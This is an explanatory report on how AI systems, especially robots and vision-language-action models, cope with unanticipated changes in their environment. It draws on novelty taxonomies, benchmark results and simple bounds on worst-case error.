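# Robustness of AI Systems to Unanticipated Changes in Their Environment

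## What is an unanticipated change, and how does it differ from an ordinary one?

Robustness, in artificial intelligence, is a system's ability to keep performing well when its surroundings or its task change. Engineers usually build it by anticipating conditions the system might encounter, collecting or simulating examples of them, training the system on those examples, and testing it on similar ones. This process doesn't show how the system will perform when the world changes in a way that nobody on the team anticipated.

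Suppose a knee-high wheeled robot delivers parcels along the pavement to people's front doors. Its *environment* is everything outside the robot that affects what its sensors register or what its actions do, including kerbs, weather, pedestrians, dogs and the traffic code. Its *policy* is the rule, usually learned from data, that it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed so far. The situations in that data, and how often each occurs, make up the *training distribution*. The engineers expected rain, darkness and crowds, so they included all three in the data. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the situations the robot meets in use.

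A toy example in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), shows why a shift matters. A model learned a sine curve from points between −π and π. Its predictions go wrong outside that interval because the training data included no points there. This model's uncertainty estimate does grow as the input leaves the interval, but Valdenegro-Toro notes that most models in practical use cannot signal uncertainty.

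A *foreseen change* is one that the designers represented in training, testing or rules, even if the system never encountered that exact instance. An *unanticipated change* is one they did not represent in any of these. The boundary between the two is less sharp than these definitions suggest.

### Five changes to one robot's world

The robot's training data might contain showers of up to 20 millimetres an hour, and then a cloudburst brings 60. The engineers thought about rain intensity and varied it, so only the value is new. Even a shallow change like this can make the robot fail badly, as the sine model does past π.

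The next kind of change is a new combination of familiar conditions. The robot's training included rain, darkness and crowds, but never a dense crowd on a wet night, when umbrellas hide the outlines its detector uses to recognize people. The engineers had considered each condition but missed how the conditions interact. They were bound to miss some combinations, because twenty conditions that can each be present or absent make more than a million of them.

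The delivery robot then encounters a new kind of vehicle. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) gives the Onewheel, a self-balancing board with a single wheel, as an example of a new object for automated cars. Suppose the robot sorts moving things into pedestrians, bicycles, cars and animals. Those categories, together with the variables the robot tracks and the relations between them, are its *ontology*, the terms in which it describes the world. A person on a Onewheel stands upright and has legs, so the robot classifies the rider as a pedestrian and predicts walking pace, an error that more rain in the training data would not have prevented.

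The Onewheel takes the robot out of a *closed world*, which has a fixed and known list of possible situations, and into an *open world*, where new kinds of situation can arise. Designers often build systems for a closed world and deploy them in an open one. For Dietterich's own insect classifier, entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups of freshwater invertebrates, and the classifier named them with about 90 per cent accuracy. But the United States alone has some 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and field samples also contain leaves and trash. The classifier mistook unfamiliar classes for familiar ones about one time in five, and familiar classes for unfamiliar ones about as often. Dietterich considered it unusable until someone fixed this problem.

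Changed traffic rules are harder to notice. Suppose cyclists used to give way to delivery robots on shared paths, but the city now requires the robots to give way to cyclists. The camera images look the same as before, and the robot's categories still fit what they show. Only the right action has changed, so a monitor that checks the images for anomalies won't detect the change.

The last change affects the goal itself. An apartment block gives its residents a shared pool of household robots, which fetch parcels from the kerb and store them wherever there is room. When the delivery robot hands a parcel to one of these machines, it is unclear whether the parcel has been "delivered to the door". The engineers defined success as a photograph of the parcel within a metre of the customer's door, which this delivery will not produce. Better sensors would not settle the matter, because the phrase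 no longer refers to a single outcome, and somebody has to decide what customers wanted from it in the first place. An *ontological shift* is a change after which a system's ontology no longer captures what matters. The Onewheel was a mild case; here the shift affects the terms of the goal, and a robot can go on pursuing the old wording after it no longer serves its purpose.

### Risk and uncertainty

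We can decide which of the five changes to prepare for by multiplying each one's probability by the harm it would do, but only when we can estimate that probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved the word *risk* for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used *uncertainty* for cases in which nobody can form such a group, generally because the situation is nearly unique.

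Heavy rain is mostly a risk in Knight's sense, a measurable uncertainty, which he wrote is in effect no uncertainty at all. A firm with a thousand robots and thirty years of weather records can estimate how many machines cloudbursts will ruin in a year, and insure them. It has no comparable records for estimating when a new kind of vehicle will arrive, and even less basis for predicting how its riders will behave around robots.

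Knight's distinction was not absolute. People express their opinions as odds anyway, and Knight thought that someone facing a single isolated decision will act the same way whether the odds rest on statistics or on judgment. Even true uncertainties show some regularity when many are grouped together. But Knight set apart extreme occurrences, those "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to predict them hardly counts as an error of judgment.

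Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that the main formalisms of machine learning leave out this kind of uncertainty, and that the field therefore overlooks robustness to "a qualitatively unknown future in an open world". According to *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024), researchers in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, mostly assume a series of fixed environments that do not differ dramatically from one another. In economics, by contrast, openness means that events occur which have no statistical relationship to what happened before.

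Knightian uncertainty differs from lack of anticipation, because an engineer can foresee a change without knowing its probability. For example, an engineer may have no idea how likely a new kind of vehicle is to appear, but still imagine one and test the robot against it.

### New to whom?

A change may be unanticipated relative to the designers, the training data or the running system. Dietterich distinguishes the *modeled universe*, everything a system's ontology can represent, from the *known universe*, everything its designer knows, and from the unbounded space of everything possible. For example, an engineer may ride a Onewheel to work every day but never think to add it to a robot's categories, so it is in the known universe but not the modeled one.

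A system may also model things its engineers don't know about. A foundation model is a large network trained on nearly all the data its makers can find, and it may have learned from thousands of pictures of a vehicle the robot's engineers have never heard of. Dietterich holds that with such models the modeled universe nearly coincides with the known one, though what they have learned may be unreliable. A robot that uses a foundation model can therefore have been trained on examples of a change its engineers did not anticipate.

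*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines the difference precisely for a running system. A reinforcement learning agent often keeps a value for each state of the world, its estimate of the reward still to come. The paper calls the set of states that have a value the agent's *aware domain*. An alley that is on the robot's map, but that the robot has never tried, is a known state of unknown worth. An underpass missing from the map is an unknown unknown until the robot enters it. In the paper's method, the agent gives a newly discovered state the average value of all known states and learns from there. The method's guarantees assume that undiscovered states are, with high probability, worth no more than that average. They also assume that the agent returns to its starting point after every episode, which a robot stuck at the bottom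 of a canal cannot do.

What counts as new to an observer changes as the observer learns. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) loosely defines an open-ended system as one that creates Knightian uncertainty in an observer who is learning, so the same system may be open-ended for one observer and predictable for another.

Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, define novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of which agent observes them. They point out that if novelty depended on the observer, two agents could be compared on the "same" novelty only if they had had identical experiences. Their definition suits a fair test, but judging whether a particular robot will cope on a particular pavement requires knowing what that robot has encountered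 before.

### Sorting changes by what has changed

Researchers usually call a change that breaks an assumption of the agent or its designers *novelty*. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, defined coping with novelty as a task. The inputs are an agent architecture, expertise that is good enough for some range of environments, and limited experience of an environment in which sudden, unannounced changes make performance worse. The agent must find when the changes occurred and what revised expertise will restore acceptable performance.

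Langley's example is an underwater vehicle designed for shallow coastal water that strays to a volcanic vent, where it meets unfamiliar upward currents and chemical reactions that degrade its batteries. Langley's problem statement covers only changes that harm the agent and last long enough to be worth learning. The agent must also learn without millions of practice runs.

Langley drew on plans for SAIL-ON, a programme on open-world novelty that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2019 to 2023. SAIL-ON's founding announcement, quoted in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), defined a novel situation as one that violates implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the outside world. This definition is broad, so the programme sorted novelties by the part of the world that changes. Langley listed nine types in 2019. The final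 version, in *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), has eight. The robot examples here are this report's own.

| Type | What is new | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without a will of their own | Bollards that rise out of the pavement |
| Agents | Beings or machines that act on purpose | Riders on one-wheeled boards |
| Actions | The behaviour of other agents | Pedestrians take to blocking robots for fun |
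| Relations | Static relations between things | House numbers run in a different order |
| Interactions | What happens when things affect one another | Gates lock when a robot touches them |
| Environment | Conditions that belong to no particular thing | A slicker surface on every pavement |
| Goals | What other agents are trying to achieve | Customers want parcels kept out of the building |
| Events | Chains of changes that nobody directly wills | Drains overflow an hour after the rain stops |

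The programme's examples come from chess. A board with more columns is a novelty of objects, and an opponent with a new opening is a novelty of agents. In a novelty of interactions, both pieces disappear when one captures the other. In an environment novelty, every piece moves forward one square every three turns. In a goal novelty, a player must capture one piece of each type to win.

The list classifies changes by where they occur, which is a poor guide to how fundamental they are. Heavier rain belongs under environment, but the crowd on the wet night fits none of the types because no single element of it is new. Molineaux and colleagues, who wrote formal tests for the eight types, also use a coarser split between changes to an environment's dynamics and changes to the process that generates scenarios. Under that split, heavier rain and a redefinition of "delivered" can fall in the same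 category, since the generator sets both the starting conditions and the measure of performance. The type of a change also doesn't determine how hard it will be to handle. Holder and colleagues report that SAIL-ON found no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance.

### Changes nobody sees and changes that don't matter

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* that any theory that generates all novelties by applying a list of transformations to defined worlds must be incomplete, because the result is just another closed world. They instead propose functions that test whether a given situation is novel and that need no method for producing one.

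The framework keeps apart the state of the world *w*, the observation *x* = P(*w*) that the sensors and their software make of it, and the agent's internal state. It also uses a record *E* of every world state the agent has been through (the record sits outside the agent, which may have forgotten most of it) and a measure *D* of how dissimilar two states are for the purposes of the task. A state *w′* is a *world novelty* if even its closest match in the record is further away than a threshold δ:

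min over *w* in *E* of *D*(*w*, *w′*) > δ

The same inequality defines an *observation novelty* when *D* compares the states only as the sensors represent them and the threshold is chosen to suit that *D*. An *agent novelty* is an input that the agent itself flags as new or cannot match to any of its internal states.

Something can be new in the world, in the robot's images, or to the robot itself without being new in all three. The Onewheel rider whom the robot labels a pedestrian is an *ignored* novelty, because the rider is new in the world and in the images but the robot doesn't notice anything new. The new give-way rule is *imperceptible*, because it doesn't change the images, and the robot cannot react to it directly. A glitch in the video feed that makes a familiar street look strange is a *faux* novelty.

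Boult and colleagues judge whether a novelty matters by *regret*, the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action. If regret stays near zero, the novelty is *managed*. They apply this to CartPole, a standard simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent observes only the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Before each push, it simulates both options with fixed assumptions about gravity, pole length and the like.

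When the researchers changed gravity or the strength of the push, the agent performed as well as before over a wide range of values, even though it never corrected its wrong model of physics. A steady sideways force on the cart made the agent perform worse, and more so as the force increased. This force directly affects which way the agent should push.

A novelty is a *nuisance* if regret computed from the full state of the world differs significantly from regret computed from the observations. For example, an invisible pendulum that occasionally knocks the pole could cause this difference.

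Newer work with language models also tries to screen out changes that make no difference. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) studies agents that type commands into a computer terminal. It classes a moved file as *weak* novelty if one obvious check reveals the new location. *Strong* novelty breaks an assumption mid-task and forces a new strategy, for example when a tool silently starts to behave differently.

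Boult and colleagues partly acknowledge the limitations of their tests. Only an oracle with access to the true state of the world can apply the test for world novelty, so the test is more useful to people analysing an agent than to the agent itself. *D* also depends on the task, so somebody must decide beforehand which differences count, even though Boult and colleagues warn that novel states may affect the task unpredictably. The problem is worse when "delivered to the door" loses its meaning, because the task that *D* and regret both refer to is then no longer well defined.

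### Three ways to stay robust

A delivery robot may keep working after a change for different reasons. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *invariant*, *responsive* and *adaptive* systems, though one machine can combine all three. An invariant system is unaffected by the change, like the CartPole agent under altered gravity. A responsive system already has a suitable reaction, as when the robot slows down because snow or leaves cover the pavement, and it will react the same way next time. An adaptive system changes itself, for instance by learning from experience how windblown dust lengthens its braking distance.

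Robustness is also relative and a matter of degree. A change can make the task harder for any system, so Jensen and colleagues compare systems with one another instead of passing or failing them. Robustness depends on the performance measure too. A robot that drives the same way in all weather may still deliver on time but have more accidents.

Other things being equal, they prefer invariance because it takes no time, though successful response and adaptation can cover a wider range of changes. Invariance also doesn't require anyone to have anticipated the change. Holder and colleagues report that some agents in SAIL-ON coped with novelties without adapting, because their approach did not depend on the details that had changed. It is hard to know beforehand whether an agent's approach will depend on the details that change.

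Prepared responses sometimes work for changes their designers didn't foresee. A rule to slow down whenever the view is poor will work in volcanic ash, even if the engineers thought only of fog. But preparing for some changes can also make a system more vulnerable to others. Dietterich calls engineered systems "robust yet fragile" because designers protect them against known hazards and then cut cost and weight until the design is close to the limit of what works. A small change in conditions can then cause a new kind of failure.

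Adaptation is the most demanding response for the agent. Langley breaks it into performing the task, monitoring for mismatches between expectation and observation, diagnosing which piece of expertise is at fault, and repairing that piece. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues go further in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, arguing that a fully developed system should be *antifragile* and, like the immune system, get better at handling adverse events by experiencing them. Either way, the change has to affect something the agent observes. The robot under the new give-way rule has nothing to learn from until a cyclist brakes hard, a fine arrives, or the city writes to the operator.

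## Does training against foreseen changes protect against unforeseen ones?

Adapting after a change is hard, so engineers mostly try to make a system robust before release by training it on the changes they expect. The simplest method, *data augmentation*, adds altered copies of the training examples. A cropped, blurred or recoloured photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the copies keep their labels and the classifier learns to disregard the alterations. Some developers of language-model agents similarly train them on altered copies of the software the agents work in.

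*Randomised simulation* varies the simulated world between practice runs. The idea is that a network trained on varied enough simulated scenes will handle a real scene as one more variation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images with random textures, lights and camera positions. On real camera images, its estimates were accurate to about 1.5 centimetres.

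*Adversarial training* means finding the changes that do the most harm and training a model on them. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One such model, π0, was very sensitive to errors in its own movements. Noise at 2.5 per cent of the maximum allowed value cut its success rate to 52.4 per cent, and at 5 per cent it failed completely. So for each recorded movement, an algorithm searches within a fixed bound for the error that most increases the model's training loss. The model then trains on both the clean and the corrupted movement, which helps it stay accurate when there is no noise.

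*Worst-case training* applies the same logic to whole environments. Let *E* be a set of environments, and let *L*(*π*, *e*) be the expected loss of policy *π* in environment *e*, its average cost over many runs there. The engineers look for the policy whose largest expected loss anywhere in *E* is as small as possible:

min over *π* of max over *e* in *E* of *L*(*π*, *e*)

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can produce a model that performs terribly in a rare environment if that makes it slightly better in a common one.

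### The set decides what is covered

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers must choose between two policies, and *E* contains dry, rainy and dark conditions. The figures below are invented and show failed deliveries per hundred.

| | Dry | Rain | Dark | Ice (not in *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2 | 12 | 4 | 15 |
| Policy B | 5 | 6 | 6 | 40 |

If four days in five are dry and the rest are split equally between rain and darkness, A averages 3.2 failures and B averages 5.2. Worst-case training still picks B, because B never has more than 6 failures within *E*, while A can have 12. But B copes with rain by braking hard at the first sign of trouble, which makes it skid on ice. If the engineers had included ice in *E*, the same formula would have picked A, but they can't tell from the calculation that ice is missing. Including every conceivable environment doesn't help either, because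 someone can nearly always describe a world in which a given policy fails.

The other three methods also depend on a set that somebody chose, though less visibly. In data augmentation, the set is the list of alterations. In randomised simulation, it is the settings that vary and their ranges. In adversarial training, it is the type and size of change the search may try. Guo and colleagues automate part of the choice with a bandit algorithm, which tries several disturbances and shifts towards the most harmful one, but it can only pick from the options people gave it.

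Training against foreseen changes can also protect against some unforeseen ones. In a well-known case, OpenAI (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a robot hand in a simulation that widened its random variations as the hand improved. The researchers then put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied two of its fingers together, and poked it with a toy giraffe. The simulation had included none of these things, but the hand could still make most of its moves, though less well. However, a glove mainly changes friction, which the simulation had varied, so the hand had already trained against the kind of disturbance the glove caused.

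### What image classifiers learned from noise

Researchers first studied this question carefully in image recognition, where the early results were discouraging. Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained classifiers on distorted photographs. The networks beat human observers on the distortion they had trained on but did very badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise (which turns random pixels black or white) did not protect a network against uniform noise (which shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount), even though people find the two hard to tell apart. The networks had learned to undo one particular pattern of damage, a much narrower skill than recognising objects in poor photographs.

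Adversarial training had a similar gap. It usually assumes that an attacker can change each pixel only up to a set limit. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun et al., 2019) introduced attacks that break this assumption by imitating effects such as fog, snow and image compression artefacts. Existing defences gave little protection against them.

Those experiments compared one artificial change with another. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to artificial changes also helps with natural ones, such as photographs that different people collected in a different way. Better classifiers tend to do better under all conditions, so they counted a model as robust only if it scored higher than its ordinary accuracy would predict. By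 this measure, robustness to artificial changes hardly carried over to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied data helped in several cases, but most of the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under natural changes remained.

More data then closed much of the gap. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP and a conventional classifier both scored 76.2 per cent on the standard ImageNet test. On sketches of the same objects, CLIP scored 60.2 per cent and the conventional classifier scored 25.2 per cent. On photographs that researchers had selected because earlier classifiers got them wrong, CLIP scored 77.1 per cent and the conventional classifier scored 2.7 per cent.

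The internet is full of sketches, so this result doesn't prove that scale produces robustness to unforeseen changes. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2024) trained CLIP models on a web-scale collection filtered down to natural photographs, and found that a significant part of CLIP's performance on drawings and other renditions came from having such images in its training data. CLIP's makers covered many changes without having to list them, which is an advance on earlier methods that protect only against changes somebody specified. But CLIP's robustness still comes mainly from having examples of those changes in its training data.

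### Moving the camera

Robots are a harder test because a mistake changes what the robot encounters next. Many researchers test vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, and the best models now succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models while changing one of seven factors at a time: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background textures, and image noise.

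The headline fall in success, from 95 per cent to below 30, applies only to changes in the camera and the starting pose. π0's success rate fell from 94.2 per cent to 15.8 when the camera moved and to 6.6 when the arm started from a different position, but only to 79.6 when the lighting changed. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, lost less than five points when the background changed. Fei and colleagues call the perturbations modest, but that understates the camera changes, which could double the camera's original distance or swing it as much as 75 degrees around the scene.

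Rewording the instruction reduced success surprisingly little, because the instruction had little influence on what the arm did. When the researchers deleted it, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, because the arm tended to carry on with the original task. Insensitivity to a change is useful only if the change is irrelevant to the task, and a test made up of harmless variations can't distinguish a policy that follows its instructions from one that ignores them.

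Fei and colleagues also found that several models performed well with extra clutter on the table but much worse when the target object was in a different place, which suggests that they had partly memorised where to reach.

The researchers then trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under changed conditions, so that the changes were now foreseen. Success rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with a moved camera, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with a new starting pose. Including a change in training therefore does not guarantee robustness to it.

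### Are the same changes still unforeseen for newer models?

Newer models score far higher on LIBERO-Plus, most of them without training on the benchmark's own perturbed data. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard on which only one entry, Fei and colleagues' retrained model, had used that data. Yang, Shen and colleagues' own model reached 69.2 per cent without it. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.03 per cent for a version of the model ABot-M0 trained only on the ordinary tasks. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.6 per cent for a fairly small model whose final training also used only the ordinary tasks.

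| Model | Trained on LIBERO-Plus data | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | All seven factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | No | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 | 53.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all tasks | No | 55.6 | 21.7 | 92.7 | 67.9 |
| The same model, retrained | Yes | 92.8 | 30.3 | 94.9 | 79.5 |
| Leap-VLA | No | 77.2 | 68.4 | 53.5 | 69.2 |
| CogACT2 | No | 91.1 | 93.0 | 99.6 | 94.6 |

CogACT2's earlier training explains much of this. Before the model practised any LIBERO task, it learned from some 2.5 million robot demonstrations and from still photographs into which software had drawn a virtual robot arm. For each photograph, the software picked a random camera position and starting pose, altered the brightness, contrast and hue, and added noise. Liang and colleagues say that they tailored none of this data to a benchmark, and there is no reason to doubt them, but the data included most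 of the benchmark's *kinds* of change. The benchmark therefore mostly tested new instances of foreseen changes. The high score shows that broad preparation carries over usefully to a new set of tasks, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle kinds of change that nobody included in training.

Leap-VLA's uneven scores fit this reading. Its fast visual component learned to predict motion and depth from video in 62 robot datasets, many with several cameras. The model handles new viewpoints and starting poses comparatively well, but under new lighting and backgrounds it trails the strongest older models by 35 to 40 points, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the light and colour of the training images.

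On a different test, LIBERO-Pro, CogACT2 was much more robust to some changes than to others. It scored 98.9 per cent with reworded instructions and 87.7 with altered objects, but 32.7 when the objects were in new places, which is an ordinary change, and 33.5 when the task itself changed. These were still the best results of any model in the comparison, and several others scored below 5 per cent on relocated objects.

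The clearest before-and-after comparison comes from RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. Its random scenes vary the clutter, background, lighting, table height and wording of the instructions. After training only on clean scenes, a model called Fast-WAM, which had no earlier robot training, succeeded 77.8 per cent of the time in clean scenes and 1.9 per cent in random ones. After training that included random scenes, it succeeded 91.8 per cent of the time in them. The second training set was also eleven times as large, but success in clean scenes rose only to 91.9 per cent, so the amount of data cannot account for most of the change. CogACT2, which had broad earlier training, succeeded 74.0 per cent of the time in random scenes after training only on clean ones, so broad training can substitute for much of the training on random scenes.

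### New instances and new kinds

A test on a physical robot supports the results from simulated kitchens, which may be misleading on their own. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, had a two-armed robot clean a dish, put a sponge into a pot, unzip a bag and fold a pair of shorts, with 50 trials for each combination of task, model and setting. They first used familiar objects in familiar places, then moved the objects, then both moved them and replaced them with unfamiliar ones, such as a toy doughnut instead of the sponge used in training.

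π0 went from an average success rate of 72.3 per cent to 66.8 and then 58.5. ACT, an older kind of policy that learns each task from scratch, went from 48.3 to 17.8 and then 5.5. On the two easiest tasks the policies had started out level, at around 85 per cent, so ACT's collapse there has nothing to do with a weaker start. π0 had trained beforehand on more than 10,000 hours of data from seven types of robot, and ACT had only the demonstrations of the task itself.

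Large-scale earlier training was not enough by itself, since RDT-1B had also trained on more than a million robot runs and succeeded only 13.5 per cent of the time even in familiar conditions. π0's loss was also much larger on one task than on average. It cleaned unfamiliar dishes 81 per cent of the time, against 87 per cent for familiar ones, but its success at unzipping bags fell from 67 per cent to 37. The toy doughnut was new to the task's training data, but π0's earlier training may well have included something like it.

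Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-GAUGE*, separate new instances from new kinds more deliberately. They built 270 simulated scenarios and ran twelve models 50 times on each. Some scenarios kept the task structures and layout rules of LIBERO's training data and varied only the details. Others introduced object types, layouts, instruction forms or task combinations that the training data did not cover. The models averaged 32.9 per cent on the new instances and 7.2 per cent on the new kinds. One model, SimpleVLA-RL, scored 8.0 per cent overall, although its reported success rate on LIBERO was 99.1 per cent.

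π0.5, a successor to π0, was the exception. It scored 64.1 per cent on new instances and 45.5 on new kinds, where the other eleven models averaged less than 4. Xiao and colleagues suggest that its joint training on very mixed data may be one reason. They also concede that they cannot check what the models encountered in earlier training, so what counts as a new kind relative to LIBERO may be an old one to π0.5.

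Combined disturbances lowered performance even further. On a scale where 100 means no loss of performance, the twelve models averaged 16.5 when the arm began in an unusual pose and its movements were noisy. They averaged 8.5 under a mix of four disturbances and 2.9 under a mix of eight. Xiao and colleagues chose these mixtures because they greatly reduced the performance of two reference models, so the scores reflect severe conditions rather than typical ones. But the pattern agrees with Fei and colleagues, who found that pairs of changes did more harm than their separate effects would predict.

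Training on single changes can partly protect against a mixture of them. Training π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus's separate perturbations raised its score under the four-way mixture by 10.9 points. Training it on variants of the mixture raised the score by 31.8 points, with fewer practice runs. The comparison is a little unfair to the separate perturbations, because the mixture included errors in the arm's movements and LIBERO-Plus has no category for these. Still, an engineer who has trained a system for rain, darkness and crowds one at a time shouldn't expect full protection when all three occur together.

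Even the changes that these benchmarks treat as new are ones that somebody thought of. Xiao and colleagues tested a disturbance only if at least two earlier studies had reported it. A benchmark can measure how well training on the changes one person thought of protects against those another person thought of, but it can't include changes that nobody thought of. The real gap is therefore probably wider than the measured one, by an unknown amount.

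### Is a new city a new kind of world?

Driving provides a larger test outside the laboratory. Wayve, a London company, trains a neural network to drive from sensor data without relying on detailed street maps. In 2021 it reported that cars trained on London's streets could drive in Cambridge, Coventry, Leeds, Liverpool and Manchester with no training data from those cities. In 2024 it began testing in San Francisco, where the system at first drove clearly worse than in Britain. About 500 hours of American data brought it up to roughly its British standard. Wayve reported all of these results itself, using its own measures.

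Leeds is mostly a new example of a familiar kind of city, with the same signs and vehicles as London and traffic on the same side of the road. But its streets are laid out differently, and a policy that had only memorised London would have failed there. So the British results do show that the network had learned general patterns of driving.

America is a mixed case. Pedestrians, lane markings and braking distances work much as they do in Britain, which is presumably why 500 hours were enough. But Americans drive on the right, four-way stops are common, and in most places drivers may turn right at a red light after stopping, while Britain has no equivalent rule. As with the delivery robot's changed give-way rule, the image is familiar but the correct action is different. No amount of British driving data contains that action, so someone had to supply it.

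Wayve could supply it because the company knew that its cars were going to America. The transfer therefore shows how easily a broadly trained system can learn a change once its makers have recognised it. This is useful to a company planning which countries to enter, but less reassuring if a city changes its rules overnight and the developers first learn of the problem from a near miss.

### What has to stay the same

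Researchers can identify more exactly what decides whether a policy survives a change when they study games, because they know every rule and can alter one at a time. In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) tested 30 strategies that never learn in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the standard game, a player earns the most by defecting against a cooperator, less from mutual cooperation, still less from mutual defection, and the least by cooperating with a defector. The researchers played every strategy against every other under 20 altered sets of payoffs.

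For 27 of the 30 strategies, the results shifted significantly at the 99 per cent level. However, multiplying all payoffs by a hundred changed nothing, and changing them unevenly while keeping their order made little difference. Some of the most disruptive changes reversed the order. When cooperating with a defector became the most rewarding outcome, cooperative strategies did better and the others did worse. The effect of a change depended more on whether it preserved the relation that a strategy exploited than on how much it altered the payoffs.

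The study also shows how a robustness score can mislead. Among ten poker strategies tested under five rule changes, the one with the highest score played at random. Kejriwal and colleagues explain that a random player has no pattern for a new rule to disrupt. Another possible explanation is that the score is a player's average result after the change, and the random player was already beating some of the others beforehand. One of the more elaborate strategies ended up with only 24 per cent of the money against it. Since one player's gain is always the other's loss, the score also cannot show when a change makes everybody play worse.

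The same principle helps to explain one of the more encouraging results from Fei and colleagues. OpenVLA-OFT normally uses a second camera on the robot's wrist. When the main camera was moved, this version succeeded 59.7 per cent of the time, compared with 16.8 per cent for a version without the wrist camera. The wrist camera travels with the hand, so its close-up view of the gripper and the object stays much the same wherever the main camera is. It would help just as much if the main camera moved for a reason no engineer had imagined, such as a child hanging a coat on its stand.

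Training against foreseen changes therefore protects against some unforeseen ones. It works when the new change disturbs the system in a way that training already varied, as the rubber glove did, or when it does not affect the relation the policy relies on. Broad training data makes both more likely. Protection is weak when familiar changes combine, and it mostly fails when the right action depends on a fact the training data could not contain, such as a new traffic rule.

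This is harder to apply before a change happens, because nobody has a list of the relations a neural network relies on. Guo and colleagues tested a tool that removes distracting details from a robot's camera image. It raised success by 22.3 points when pixels were dead and by 4.0 points on average across all visual disturbances, but it did not help with non-visual disturbances, such as those in the robot's movements or instructions. Kejriwal and colleagues know every payoff, yet they still describe their method as one that measures damage afterwards. They have to play the tournament to find out how a new change will reorder the strategies.

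## What can be proved about robustness when the change is not specified?

An experiment can test only the changes that somebody chose to include, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every change of some general kind. Proofs may therefore be a better guide to changes nobody thought of. Some existing proofs establish limits that no system can exceed, and others show what a system must have learned to cope with such changes.

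### Two worlds that look the same

The delivery robot's give-way rule shows the simplest limit. The robot learned to drive when cyclists had to give way to it. Overnight the city council either keeps this rule (Keep) or reverses it (Switch), and nobody tells the robot. The robot's training data are the same in both cases, and so is the camera image when a cyclist approaches the next morning. But the robot should drive on in Keep and give way in Switch.

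A policy's actions can depend only on its observations and perhaps some added randomness. The observations are the same in both worlds, so the robot drives on with the same probability *p* in both. It errs with probability 1 − *p* in Keep and *p* in Switch. These add up to 1, so the robot errs at least half the time in at least one of the worlds. More data of the same sort, a larger network or worst-case training won't help. Tossing a coin gives the best available guarantee, because it errs exactly half the time in each world. These limits hold until the robot gets some feedback, which may come only after it has hit someone.

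Engineers can break the tie by assuming that rules stay as they were. The robot then always drives on, and it never errs in Keep. Machine learning makes this assumption by default, and it is usually reasonable. If councils reverse such a rule once in fifty cases, the robot errs in only 2 per cent of cases on average. But it errs every time in Switch, so the assumption improves the average result and makes the worst case worse.

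An informative observation can improve both. Suppose the robot sees a give-way sign at 80 per cent of crossings in Switch, and at 20 per cent in Keep, where some old signs are still standing. A robot that obeys the signs errs 20 per cent of the time in either world. In general, let *V* be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any set of observations. Then for every policy:

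larger of the two error rates ≥ (1 − *V*) / 2

With the signs, *V* is 0.6 and the limit is 0.2, which the sign-obeying robot reaches. Without them, *V* is 0 and the limit is 0.5. But the signs help only a robot that already connects them with the rule, so even an informative observation is useful only with some earlier knowledge.

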